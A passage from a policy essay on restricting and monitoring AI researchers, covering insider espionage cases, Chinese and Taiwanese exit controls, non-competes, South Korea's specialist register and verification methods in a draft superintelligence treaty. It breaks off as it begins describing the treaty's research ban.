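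The Foreign Office refused 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, the Guardian reported in 2023. Part of the increase probably came from wider rules, because the government added advanced conventional weapons to its concerns in 2020 and extended the scheme from students to researchers in 2021. A government can therefore stop a thousand people a year from taking up sensitive research, but it is hard to find out how many of them would have misused the research, since they never started it.

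An AI version of the FBI check would suit a government that wants to protect model weights. A version of the British scheme would suit one that wants to limit who learns to build frontier models, but only if other countries adopted similar schemes. A student Britain refuses can still apply to a university in Singapore or Beijing, or read the published papers at home.

### Insiders who pass the checks

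AI laboratories already do some vetting. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November, which reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta kept other staff out of the building that houses its most advanced AI group. Anthropic also warned investors that people with false identities were applying for its jobs, a deception that checks before hiring have a good chance of exposing.

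Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks these efforts are inadequate. In NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Coxon estimated a 90 percent chance that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies, and called for mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in aerospace. This is one former employee's judgement, and the article identifies no spy. Coxon's view also conflicts with Anthropic's statement to the Financial Times that its vetting is strict. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the kind of information that Banks and Gillibrand want companies to report.

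The June order would not have applied to the suspect in the best-documented recent case. In October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a listening device behind a television in a conference room that executives used. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him throughout 2025 and 2026. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, but Mint's *AI national security threat* notes that he is also a lawful permanent resident of the United States. He was therefore not a foreign person under the order.

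A review of foreign contacts might have raised concerns if it had covered permanent residents and investigators had learned of the WhatsApp messages. But many people stay in touch with influential acquaintances in their home country. According to prosecutors, Alfozan told the royal contact that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested, so a check before hiring might have found nothing to worry about. OpenAI says that it identified him as the person who planted the device and that it contacted the FBI. These are still allegations, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, code or customer data.

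In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing AI secrets. The Justice Department said when it first charged him that he had secretly worked to enrich himself and two companies in China while employed at Google. Investigators cannot find a second job before someone takes it, so they need to keep checking people, and even then they depend on records or on colleagues who notice something odd.

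Periodic checks also leave gaps. If an employer vets everyone every three years, and a disqualifying event is equally likely at any time, the employer will learn of it about 18 months late on average, unless someone reports it sooner. Constant monitoring would shorten the delay, but it would intrude further into the private lives of thousands of employees, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

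The FBI's vetting of people with access to dangerous pathogens may have cleared the person who posted the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and helped persuade Congress to create the vetting system. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory. Ivins kept his access to dangerous pathogens until 2007, about four years after the checks began. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later said that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

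Laboratories can limit the damage a spy could do through measures that don't rely on one person's honesty, such as requiring two people to approve any transfer of weights, so that a spy would need an accomplice. These measures protect files and equipment much better than they protect the knowledge an engineer retains after resigning.

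## Limits on leaving the country and on working for a rival

Governments and employers use two kinds of rules to keep a departing engineer's knowledge from a rival. Exit controls ban the engineer from leaving the country or require a travel permit, while employment restrictions allow travel but forbid certain work, such as a job with a competitor.

Export controls, including the deemed-export rule, apply only when someone hands over technology. An exit control, by contrast, could stop a researcher in Hangzhou from attending a wedding in Toronto, even if the researcher carried no laptop and talked to nobody about work. It would not apply if the researcher stayed at home and explained an unpublished training method to a friend in Toronto by video call, although an export control might. Exit controls are therefore a poor way to protect a particular secret, but they are better suited to protecting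 tacit knowledge.

### China's travel controls

In about eighteen months, China went from advising AI specialists not to visit one country to requiring permits for some of their families. Apart from one published order, most of what outsiders know about these controls comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

In March 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised, but did not order, AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States because of concerns about data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their foreign trips but did not always need approval, according to The Straits Times.

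In March 2026, China stopped two founders of Manus, which makes AI agents, from leaving the country. Manus had moved its headquarters and main engineers from China to Singapore before Meta bought it for about $2 billion in December 2025. China's economic planning agency summoned Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Nobody had charged them with a crime. Both lived in Singapore, so China could stop them from leaving only because they had come to Beijing for the meeting.

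In April China ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By August Beijing planned to lift the travel ban once Meta had done so, and Xiao had told staff to expect a return to Singapore soon, according to another Financial Times report, cited in RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*. Most of the earlier investors would join the managers in buying the company back for roughly what Meta had paid. If the plan went ahead, the founders would take their knowledge back out of China, so the ban seems to have worked mainly as leverage over the sale. It also gave other Chinese founders abroad a reason to stay away from Beijing.

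Bloomberg reported in May that selected staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval to travel abroad. The rule brought private companies into a practice that state employers have followed for years. Many state employers keep their workers' passports. A retired civil servant in Anhui told BBC Chinese that a former employer still had the passport it collected around 2018, according to Capital FM's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*. Staff there had to explain each trip, and managers approved family visits more readily than holidays.

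By late September the government had told several founders and company heads that their close relatives needed permission too. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that officials planned to add more people over time, but could not establish whether every listed person's family had to comply. The September report is consistent with the one from May, but both relied on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The government has not published the list or its criteria, and nobody outside the government knows how a person gets off it.

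### What Order No. 841 allows

The published law is State Council Order No. 841, a 19-article regulation on entering and leaving China. The government issued it on 22 July 2026, according to Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026). Xinhua, the official news agency, announced it on 31 July in *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), and it took effect on 15 September.

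Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) contains three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. The first two cover people who have served a short detention for passport or border offences, and people who broke the law abroad in ways that harmed national security or interests. Both carry bans of six months to three years. The third ground, which is the one relevant to AI, applies to a citizen who, in Sinocism's translation, "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

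The third ground is looser than the first two. An exit restriction imposed on this ground has no maximum length. It does not require a prior penalty, as the ground for passport offences does, and officials need to find only that the violation "may" endanger security. The commerce ministry and other central departments make the decision, so *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the provision as a way of enforcing export controls through immigration law.

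Even so, the order does not forbid experts to travel. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not use it to hold someone solely because of an occupation or employer, and that it creates no general system of exit permits. The order therefore can't be the whole legal basis for the permits that Bloomberg described, which apply to people who have broken no rule. A more likely basis is a 2013 law that lets the authorities stop any citizen who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving. That law requires no violation and was already in force when officials held the Manus founders. For a researcher at DeepSeek, the older law and the unpublished list probably matter more than the new order.

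The order could still come close to restricting people by occupation, depending on what counts as a violation. Song and Guan advise companies to take particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a competitor abroad, and they say a conversation could possibly count as a transfer. Hamamoto cites a separate rule on foreign investment, in force since July, that bars companies from moving prohibited technology abroad by sending staff or giving technical guidance. RTP reported that Beijing was also considering adding AI agents to its export-control list. Moving engineers to Singapore, as Manus did, might then be a violation if the company lacked permission, and officials could bar those engineers from leaving.

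Article 6 requires officials to give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge a ban. They may withhold the notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and the person then can't appeal until they learn of the ban some other way. This exception could cover many technology cases, because the ban itself rests on a security risk. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that people could easily lose the protections in the text because China now defines national security so broadly. Capital FM reported that citizens have no way to look up whether they are under a ban, so many find out at the airport or when they apply for a passport.

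Foreigners face different rules. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) says Article 5 lets officials stop foreigners on certain sanctions lists from leaving, but the translated text mentions only refusing them entry or travel documents. According to The Jerusalem Post, two decrees from April do allow exit bans on employees of foreign companies that help enforce foreign sanctions against China.

China's internet regulator has said the order targets illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. By 6 November, Hamamoto had found no detailed rules for applying the order and no reported case of a ban under it.

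### Taiwan's approval rule

Taiwan also requires some specialists to get permission to travel, but only to mainland China. Under a 2022 amendment to its law on relations with the mainland, the rule covers people whose work on "national core key technologies" gets more than a set share of its funding from the government. It still applies to them for three years after they leave the job or the funding ends. Someone who travels without approval can be fined between NT$2 million and NT$10 million, roughly US$60,000 to US$300,000.

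The government publishes the list of technologies. The first version, from December 2023, had 22 entries, including the manufacture of chips at 14 nanometres or below. Unlike DeepSeek researchers, engineers can therefore check whether the rule applies before they accept a publicly funded job, and they know when the restriction will end.

The rule is clear, but it leaves gaps. An engineer whose work is entirely privately funded can fly to Shanghai without permission, even with the same skills as a colleague on a state project. A Chinese recruiter could also meet a restricted engineer in Tokyo. The rule makes it harder to take a job on the mainland, but it would not prevent the engineer from working for a Chinese company's office elsewhere.

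### Americans in Chinese chip factories

The United States has restricted its own people from working for a rival without stopping them from travelling. Export rules usually apply to people only when they transfer technology, according to National Law Review. In October 2022 the Commerce Department went further by requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China, even if no American technology was involved. An American could break the rule by repairing a Japanese machine in such a factory, even using only general experience.

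The term "US persons" covers American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone physically in the United States. The rule therefore restricts many people whom the deemed-export rule does not. A Chinese-born engineer with a green card may see controlled technology in California without a licence, but needs one to help an advanced chip factory in Wuhan.

The department announced the rule on 7 October, and the part about people took effect on 12 October. By then the Dutch company ASML had told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese producer. The rule changed what workers did within five days largely because a few large employers gave the orders, and those employers had a strong reason to act because deliberate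 violations of export law can lead to prison.

Americans employed by Chinese companies had a harder choice. The Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and for some of them obeying the rule could mean leaving a firm they had helped to build. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, stayed. The company's annual report for 2024 gave his nationality as Chinese, though earlier reports had given it as American. People can escape a rule based on nationality by changing their nationality, although few will do that for a job.

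The quick withdrawals are good evidence that employers complied, but much weaker evidence of what China lost. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The phone suggests that the Americans' departure didn't stop the most advanced work, but it doesn't prove that they were unimportant, because SMIC was already making some 7-nanometre chips before the rule.

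The 2022 rule was about chips, so it generally doesn't cover an American who moves to Hangzhou to train an ordinary language model. A government could write a similar rule for frontier AI, but it would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can identify an advanced chip factory much more easily than a team working on a new training method.

### Non-competes and paid leave

Some companies put non-compete clauses in employment contracts, which bar employees from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. Employers sometimes combine these with garden leave, during which the employee is paid but does no work. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes to stop some of its British staff from joining rivals for up to a year, while still paying them.

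It seems plausible that keeping a particular method secret delays a capable rival by only some months. If so, much of the method's value will be gone by the time an engineer bound by a one-year non-compete starts the new job, though the engineer's general skill will last longer. A non-compete can therefore protect secrets fairly well without being permanent, but the company has to pay a highly skilled person not to work.

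California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. A law that took effect in 2024 extended this refusal to contracts signed elsewhere. An OpenAI researcher can therefore usually resign and join Anthropic straight away. The researcher still may not take files or reveal trade secrets. Courts can restrict a person's work when there is evidence of theft, but an employer in California can't get such an order just because a former employee knows its trade secrets. In 2017 a federal judge ordered Uber to take Anthony Levandowski off its work on laser sensors, after evidence that he had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving Google's self-driving car project.

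The laboratories can instead pay people to stay, for example with shares that employees receive only if they remain for several years. This works until a rival offers more, as Meta did when it tried to hire OpenAI's staff.

Chinese law is more favourable to employers. It allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, if the company pays them monthly compensation. DeepSeek could in principle use one to keep an engineer from joining Alibaba. That would protect DeepSeek but not help the Chinese state, which has no obvious reason to care which Chinese company employs the engineer. Likewise, when a researcher moves from DeepMind to another laboratory in London, Google loses an employee but the researcher's skills stay in Britain.

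### Retention and the right to leave

The rules differ in how much freedom they leave the person and in whether they ever end.

| Control | May the person travel? | May the person work for a rival? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's unpublished list | With permission | Not abroad, unless officials let the person go | Unknown |
| Order No. 841, technology ground | Not abroad | Not abroad | No limit in the text |
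| Taiwan's approval rule | Yes, but to mainland China only with permission | Outside the mainland, yes | Three years after the work or funding ends |
| US-persons rule | Yes | Not in advanced Chinese chipmaking without a licence | When the person stops being a US person |
| DeepMind's non-competes | Yes | No | Within about a year |

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right binding on the states that have ratified it, with exceptions for purposes such as national security. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), a restriction must be non-discriminatory, necessary, proportionate and the least restrictive measure that would work. The government must also explain specifically how the person's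 departure would threaten security.

In 1999, the UN committee that interprets the covenant concluded that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in 2006 in the case of Bartik, a former Russian rocket engineer who could not get a passport to visit his sick father in Germany. One of the court's reasons was that someone who wants to betray a secret can do so without travelling.

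That reason is weaker for AI researchers if the main concern is tacit knowledge. An engineer can email a secret, but not the judgement built up over ten years of failed training runs. But this argument for a ban makes it hard to say when the ban should end. Secrets go out of date, whereas a good researcher may stay useful to a rival for an entire career, so a government relying on it could keep the person in the country for decades.

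The permits for relatives are the hardest of China's measures to justify, because a researcher's child usually has no knowledge to protect. The technology ground in Order No. 841 is easier to defend, because it at least requires the person to have done something wrong, but its secret, open-ended bans would probably still fail the proportionality test.

The practical case for keeping researchers from leaving is strongest for a small group that officials can already name. DeepSeek's 31 core researchers are such a group, and a rival that hired ten of them at once might learn a great deal. A permit system can prevent this fairly cheaply, at least while the researchers want to keep their homes and careers in China.

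Travel restrictions may have the opposite effect on people who are not yet on the list, by encouraging them to leave. Bloomberg warned in a May report that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying at home and going abroad earlier in their careers. If a new graduate with job offers in Hangzhou and London joins the Hangzhou company and does outstanding work, the government may stop the graduate, and perhaps a future spouse, from leaving. Starting in London keeps both choices open. The incentive to leave is strongest for people who expect to become important, and officials can't easily identify them in advance. Chinese researchers who are already abroad also have a reason to stay there, because going home could mean losing the freedom to leave again.

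A published rule with a fixed end would give researchers less reason to leave early than an unpublished list with no known end, since they could decide that a good job was worth three years of restrictions. Other factors also affect how many will leave.

Exit controls are meant to keep know-how from a rival. They do much less to prevent dangerous AI, because researchers can go on building it at home. A rule like the American one of 2022 would do more to prevent it. A country that joined an international halt could forbid its citizens to work on frontier models anywhere in the world but still let them live where they liked. The rule wouldn't stop citizens of countries outside the halt, and a few determined researchers might change nationality to avoid it.

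## Registering and monitoring researchers

A government can stop a researcher at the airport only if it already knows that the researcher has important skills. The simplest way to know is to keep a register of experts. The government can then monitor what those people are doing, and verification lets another government check whether the agreed rules are being kept. Scher defines verification broadly, as any method that gives one party good reason to be more confident that another is keeping to them.

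Suppose a researcher in Seoul trains language models. A register would give the South Korean government the researcher's name and employer, and through monitoring the government might learn that the researcher spent last week testing a new training method. If an international agreement banned such tests, China would want to know about this too, but it would have little reason to trust what South Korea reported. A state with a secret AI project would probably monitor its researchers closely to stop them from talking to outsiders, so strong domestic monitoring can make it harder for other states to verify compliance.

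### South Korea's register

In 2022 South Korea passed a law that lets the government designate specialists in important industries. Officials were worried about Chinese companies hiring Korean engineers. *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* (Lee, 2022) reports that the country had 453 technology leaks between 2018 and 2021.

Under the *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022), a company that holds a "strategic technology" may ask the trade minister to designate particular jobs or people. The minister may do so after a committee chaired by the prime minister has considered the request. The *Enforcement Decree of the Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022) requires the company to submit each person's name, date of birth, career and education, and to explain why the person needs designating, for how long, and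 how it will prevent leaks.

The company may then sign a contract with the specialist that restricts moves to the same kind of business abroad for a stated period. The contract can also require the specialist to report later jobs and can offer allowances and career support. The government must prepare measures that encourage designated people to stay, and may pay part of the cost.

The company can also ask for a specialist's immigration records if the specialist consents, if there is serious concern that technology will leak abroad, or if there is substantial reason to suspect a breach of the contract or theft of the technology. The trade ministry gets the records from the justice ministry and passes them to the company, so the company can learn about a specialist's foreign travel without their consent.

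This is narrower than the scheme Lee described before the law took effect. Under that scheme, businesses in 12 sectors would have to register their engineers, and the government would monitor the engineers' travel. The Asia Business Daily's *'Core Technology' Companies Face Tougher Overseas Sales* reported that officials planned to start with people who had consented and add others through later legislation. The 2022 text makes registration optional for the company and allows officials to release travel records only case by case. Article 14, which contains these rules, still appears under the same heading in the Act as amended in December 2024 (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024).

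The register was not designed for AI researchers. The education ministry's *2026년 첨단산업 특성화대학 재정지원사업 계획(안)* (2025) lists the strategic fields as chips, batteries, displays and biotechnology, plus robotics and defence, which were added in May 2025. The law firm Shin & Kim lists the same six. An engineer who designs memory chips for AI data centres could probably be registered, but one who trains language models probably could not.

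A ministry official told Lee that companies had asked for restrictions on departing staff, but that many were reluctant to hand over names. They treat the list of their best engineers as a trade secret, and some keep staff from finding out who works in other departments. If the government's database leaked, competitors would know whom to recruit. Since the Act lets companies choose whom to put forward, the register may well omit some of the most important people.

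South Korea can tolerate these gaps, because a company that leaves out its best engineer mostly puts its own secrets at risk. The same design would not work for a ban on dangerous research, because a company breaking the ban would not submit the names of the people doing the work.

### Article IX of the draft treaty

Article IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each country to have an agency that finds and gets to know people working close to the restricted topics, and tells them where the limits are. The agency would also punish violations, with penalties proportionate to the offence but severe enough to deter others. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and prison terms for disclosing nuclear secrets. They also suggest that countries could consider treating the deliberate development of superintelligence as a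 crime against humanity.

The agency would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. For example, an engineer trying to make a medical model cheaper might find a method that makes every large model cheaper to train. The agency would have to share the engineer's report with the treaty's Research Controls division, where every member country has a representative, so officials from Beijing could learn of a discovery made in California.

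Article IX suggests three methods for international checks and leaves room for more. American and Chinese officials could interview the relevant researchers, and each researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Inspectors could track these researchers' employment status. If forty former DeepSeek engineers left their jobs in the same month and no new employer appeared in the records, inspectors would have reason to ask why. The United States and China could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to develop AI.

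An earlier version of the treaty accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In that version, *Article IX* allowed inspectors to monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", and an international agency would have carried out the interviews and audits. The later paper dropped the tracking of whereabouts and gave the interviews and audits to the United States and China.

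Location tracking could catch someone who has a university job on paper but spends every week at a military base. A state running a secret project could easily falsify an employment record, so inspectors who rely on employment status alone could miss such people. But location data would also show visits to a clinic, a mosque or an opposition party's meetings. If the researcher's own government could see the data, it might notice a visit to the foreign inspectors' office and identify a whistleblower. Dropping location tracking was probably the right decision, because inspectors are more likely to learn of a secret project from an insider than from location data.

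### Finding secret projects

Scher starts from this treaty and considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with its own data centres and excellent security. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, although such companies are known to inspectors and generally obey the law. Academics or small groups might continue their work for ideological reasons. They have few resources, so they would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach to AI.

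Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers who expose secret projects, modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the commission collects. The programme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, protects informants' identities and forbids retaliation. Under a similar scheme, whistleblowers could reveal a project that left no trace outside a guarded building.

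The commission pays rewards out of penalties on companies, but a government caught running a secret AI project might refuse to pay any penalty. Other countries would probably have to fund the rewards in advance. Large rewards would also attract false reports, so inspectors would need a way to check what they were told.

Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, follow payments for chips and salaries, and talk to people close to a researcher. This is much easier if they already have the researcher's name, which is one reason a register is useful. Finding a project that nobody suspects is harder. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START let each side check compliance with its own satellites and sensors, and forbid the other side to interfere with them. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they are little help in finding a few dozen chips in an office basement.

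Analysts could also read scientific papers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it looks for undeclared nuclear work. A lack of papers can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and concluded that there was a secret bomb project. A ban on AI research would remove this clue, because law-abiding researchers would stop publishing too. Reading papers would mostly catch people who defied the ban openly.

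False alarms are another danger. Scher cites an official British review from 2004 on the methods agencies have used to find secret weapons programmes. The same review found serious flaws in the intelligence behind the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A similar mistake about AI could lead treaty members to impose sanctions on a country that had complied.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. If two former colleagues gave different reasons for leaving the same laboratory, inspectors could follow this up. The presence of an official from the researcher's own government might protect the researcher from bullying, but few people would admit to working on a state secret in front of that official. A refusal to talk privately is also weak evidence that a researcher is hiding something. Before the 2003 war, UN inspectors had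 trouble getting Iraqi scientists to speak without a witness or a tape recorder, yet Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programme.

Inspectors could also search offices and computers, because researchers usually keep notes and code. Under the chemical weapons treaty, members can demand an inspection anywhere in another member country at short notice, and that country cannot refuse. No country has ever used this power. This may be because governments fear the political damage of accusing one another so directly, and the same fear could deter inspections under an AI treaty.

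Polygraphs are less promising. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff, but scientists have not established that they work as screening tools. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 researchers belong to a secret project, and polygraph tests flag 8 of them and 15 percent of everyone else. About 750 innocent people would fail along with the 8. Scher suggests using weak signals like this only as a reason to investigate further, and recommends research into better lie detection.

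Police could also run sting operations, as they do against drug dealers and people trying to buy weapons materials. An undercover officer might offer a researcher a job on an illegal project, or offer to rent chips to such a project. This could work well against small groups that have to recruit strangers, since any recruit could be a police officer. A state could avoid this by choosing people it had known for years.

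Leaders can make it easier for people to report secret AI work. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. Scher proposes that national leaders similarly declare secret AI work a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. This would give honest officials some protection, but a leader who had personally approved a secret project could make the same declaration.

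### Checking known laboratories

Inspectors have an easier task at laboratories that have declared themselves, because they can require these laboratories to cooperate. Several of Scher's methods for these organisations would monitor staff directly.

| Method | Precedent | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | Government inspectors at every US nuclear plant since 1978 | Projects that don't match what the laboratory declared | An auditor may not recognise a banned idea in unfamiliar code |
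| Monitoring software on work devices | Tools that companies and security agencies use to prevent leaks | Banned experiments, code and messages | Staff can use a personal laptop |
| Controlled workplaces | Secure government rooms where personal devices are forbidden | Attempts to get around the software | Staff can still work at home |
| Signed statements | US law that makes executives certify their company's accounts | A project that managers are hiding from colleagues | Signers may lie, or may not know |

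The statements would come from at least five employees in different divisions, each confirming that the laboratory was not doing or planning banned research. A manager hiding such research would have to deceive several people or persuade them to risk punishment. The method is cheap, but Scher concedes that it would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A company could pick five people who had never heard of the project.

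Resident auditors can learn more than people who visit once a year, because they hear about new teams and unexplained meetings. But AI auditors would have to understand methods nobody had seen before, whereas reactor inspectors watch equipment that changes slowly. Anyone expert enough to audit AI research would probably be a former frontier researcher, and might belong on the register too.

Scher ranks AI-assisted code review above all of these for declared laboratories. An AI system would read the laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether anything looked like banned research. The company could keep its other secrets, and no person would need to read most employees' work. Inspectors would still have to make sure the laboratory had submitted all its code and nobody had manipulated the system into missing a violation.

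Scher's rankings are an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best for secret projects, and for declared laboratories prefers automated checks on code and on how people use AI models. Controlled workplaces rank last of the 12 methods for declared laboratories, so if Scher is right, a treaty could leave out some of the most intrusive controls on researchers without losing much.

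### How long a project could stay secret

Whistleblowing should work better against large projects, since they have more people who might talk. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each member independently has a 2 percent chance per year of exposing the project. The chance that one person keeps quiet for three years is then 0.98³, or about 94 percent, and the chance that everyone does is that number raised to the power of the number of members. A project with 5 members has a 74 percent chance of staying secret for three years. With 20 members the chance is 30 percent, and with 200 it is about 1 in 180,000.

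If each member had a 2 percent chance of talking each year, a group the size of DeepSeek's core of 31 researchers would have about a 15 percent chance of keeping a project secret for three years. Rewards for talking could reduce that chance considerably. If they raised each person's yearly chance of talking to 5 percent, a 20-member project would have only a 5 percent chance of staying secret for three years, although a 5-member one would still have a 46 percent chance.

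The assumption that members act independently is doubtful. The same officials choose them, probably for their loyalty, and they may all live on one guarded site and fear the same punishment. If one member would never talk, the others are probably less likely to talk.

Differences in loyalty between projects matter a lot, even if the average person is just as likely to talk. Suppose half of all secret projects have very loyal staff, who each have a 0.2 percent yearly chance of exposing the project, and the other half have discontented staff, who each have a 3.8 percent chance. The average is still 2 percent.

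| Members | Chance of three years' secrecy if everyone acts independently at 2% | Chance if half of projects are loyal and half discontented |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 76% |
| 20 | 30% | 49% |
| 200 | About 0.0005% | 15% |

Nearly all of the 15 percent comes from the loyal projects. An inspector who relied on the simple calculation would conclude that no project with 200 members could stay hidden, but in this example about one in seven would.

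The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly the simple calculation can fail. It employed tens of thousands of people after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Western governments had suspicions but learned much of its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. If only 10,000 people could have exposed the programme, each acting independently, it would have had an even chance of staying secret for 15 years only if each person had a roughly 1 in 200,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. Many of the staff probably did not know the purpose of their work, and those who did had few safe ways to tell anyone abroad.

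Members can also encourage each other to talk, and a frightening experiment or a colleague's arrest might make many of them want to talk at once. The calculation also leaves out spouses, suppliers and former colleagues, who may notice something even if every member keeps quiet. For these reasons, a large project is still riskier to hide than a small one, but the exact percentages are very unreliable.

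### Data centres that nobody has declared

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A group could use one to test research ideas, or to run AI systems that think of ideas and write the code for experiments. Small experiments need few chips, and a small team has few people who might expose it.

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about centres with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform the 10²⁴ training operations that the treaty prohibits. If more chips sped up the work in proportion, 100 would take about four months and 1,000 about 12 days. A cluster that inspectors might never find could therefore train a prohibited model within months, though not a current frontier model, which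 takes far more computation.

Inspectors could make a secret discovery less useful by reviewing the code for every large training run in a declared data centre. A group that had found a better training method on a few hidden chips would then risk being caught if it used the method there to train a bigger model. This is another approach Scher prefers, and it wouldn't require inspectors to know who had made the discovery. But it wouldn't stop a state that had hidden enough chips to train the bigger model in secret too.

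Such a state can still be exposed through its people as long as it needs experts as well as chips. Registers, interviews and whistleblowers would reveal much less if AI systems replaced the experts.

### Political repression and safeguards

A government could use these tools to silence people it dislikes, such as an AI researcher who has criticised the police. Under a treaty like this one, it could have an official reason to follow the researcher's employment, put monitoring software on their work laptop and search their files. It could also accuse them of banned research, an accusation that few outsiders could judge. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse the methods for political repression and excessive surveillance, and that even well-meaning officials might suppress legitimate research by mistake.

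South Korea's more modest plan raised similar fears in a democracy. Choi Joon-sun, a law professor at Sungkyunkwan University, told Lee that the plan could become an excuse for monitoring private citizens. An engineer at a large company asked who would find it reasonable for the government to collect information about their holidays. The list would also include foreign engineers, and a lawyer warned that having to tell them could make recruiting harder. These comments were about a plan, so they are evidence of distrust but not of actual abuse.

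Scher and colleagues reply that continuing to build more powerful AI carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would have unrivalled power. They also note that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

The first reply is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and a few people could control it. Someone who doubts either claim would be accepting definite surveillance to avoid an uncertain danger. The second reply is weaker, because a government that already watches its citizens may be the one that should least be given more power to do so. The extra harm would also vary by country. China already restricts the travel of AI specialists and some of their families, so an official list of researchers might change less there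 than in a country that has never kept one.

The proposed safeguards include giving several countries joint control, limiting each authority to a narrow purpose and making the system's operation more transparent. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Automated tools could examine code and messages and show a person only what looked like a violation. Drawing on South Korea's law, a treaty could also require a stated period for each person's registration and list the grounds on which officials may look at travel records.

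Safeguards for secrecy can conflict with oversight. To protect researchers' privacy and countries' secrets, Scher and colleagues suggest adopting intelligence agencies' rule that nobody may pass on shared information without permission from the country that supplied it. Under that rule, agencies can need permission even to share the information with the bodies that oversee them. A government could then watch an innocent researcher for years without the researcher, a court or the country's parliament finding out.

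## Banning research and reviewing publications

A research ban applies to a subject, such as cheaper ways to train large models, and covers everyone who works on it, even people who could pass a background check or get a licence. Lawmakers therefore don't need to decide who counts as a specialist. They do have to define the subject before inspectors can look for violations, and the definition must be clear enough for a doctoral student with eight GPUs to tell whether a planned experiment is legal.

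A law can forbid people to research a subject, teach it or publish what they find. If a government only wants to keep know-how from a rival, limits on teaching and publishing may be enough, since its own laboratories can continue the research in secret. But preventing anyone from building dangerous AI requires banning the research too, because a laboratory can use a method without publishing it.

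### Article VIII of the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains an unusually specific ban, in Article VIII. It restricts research that would materially advance the world towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) or make the treaty harder to verify. Four kinds of research fall under it:

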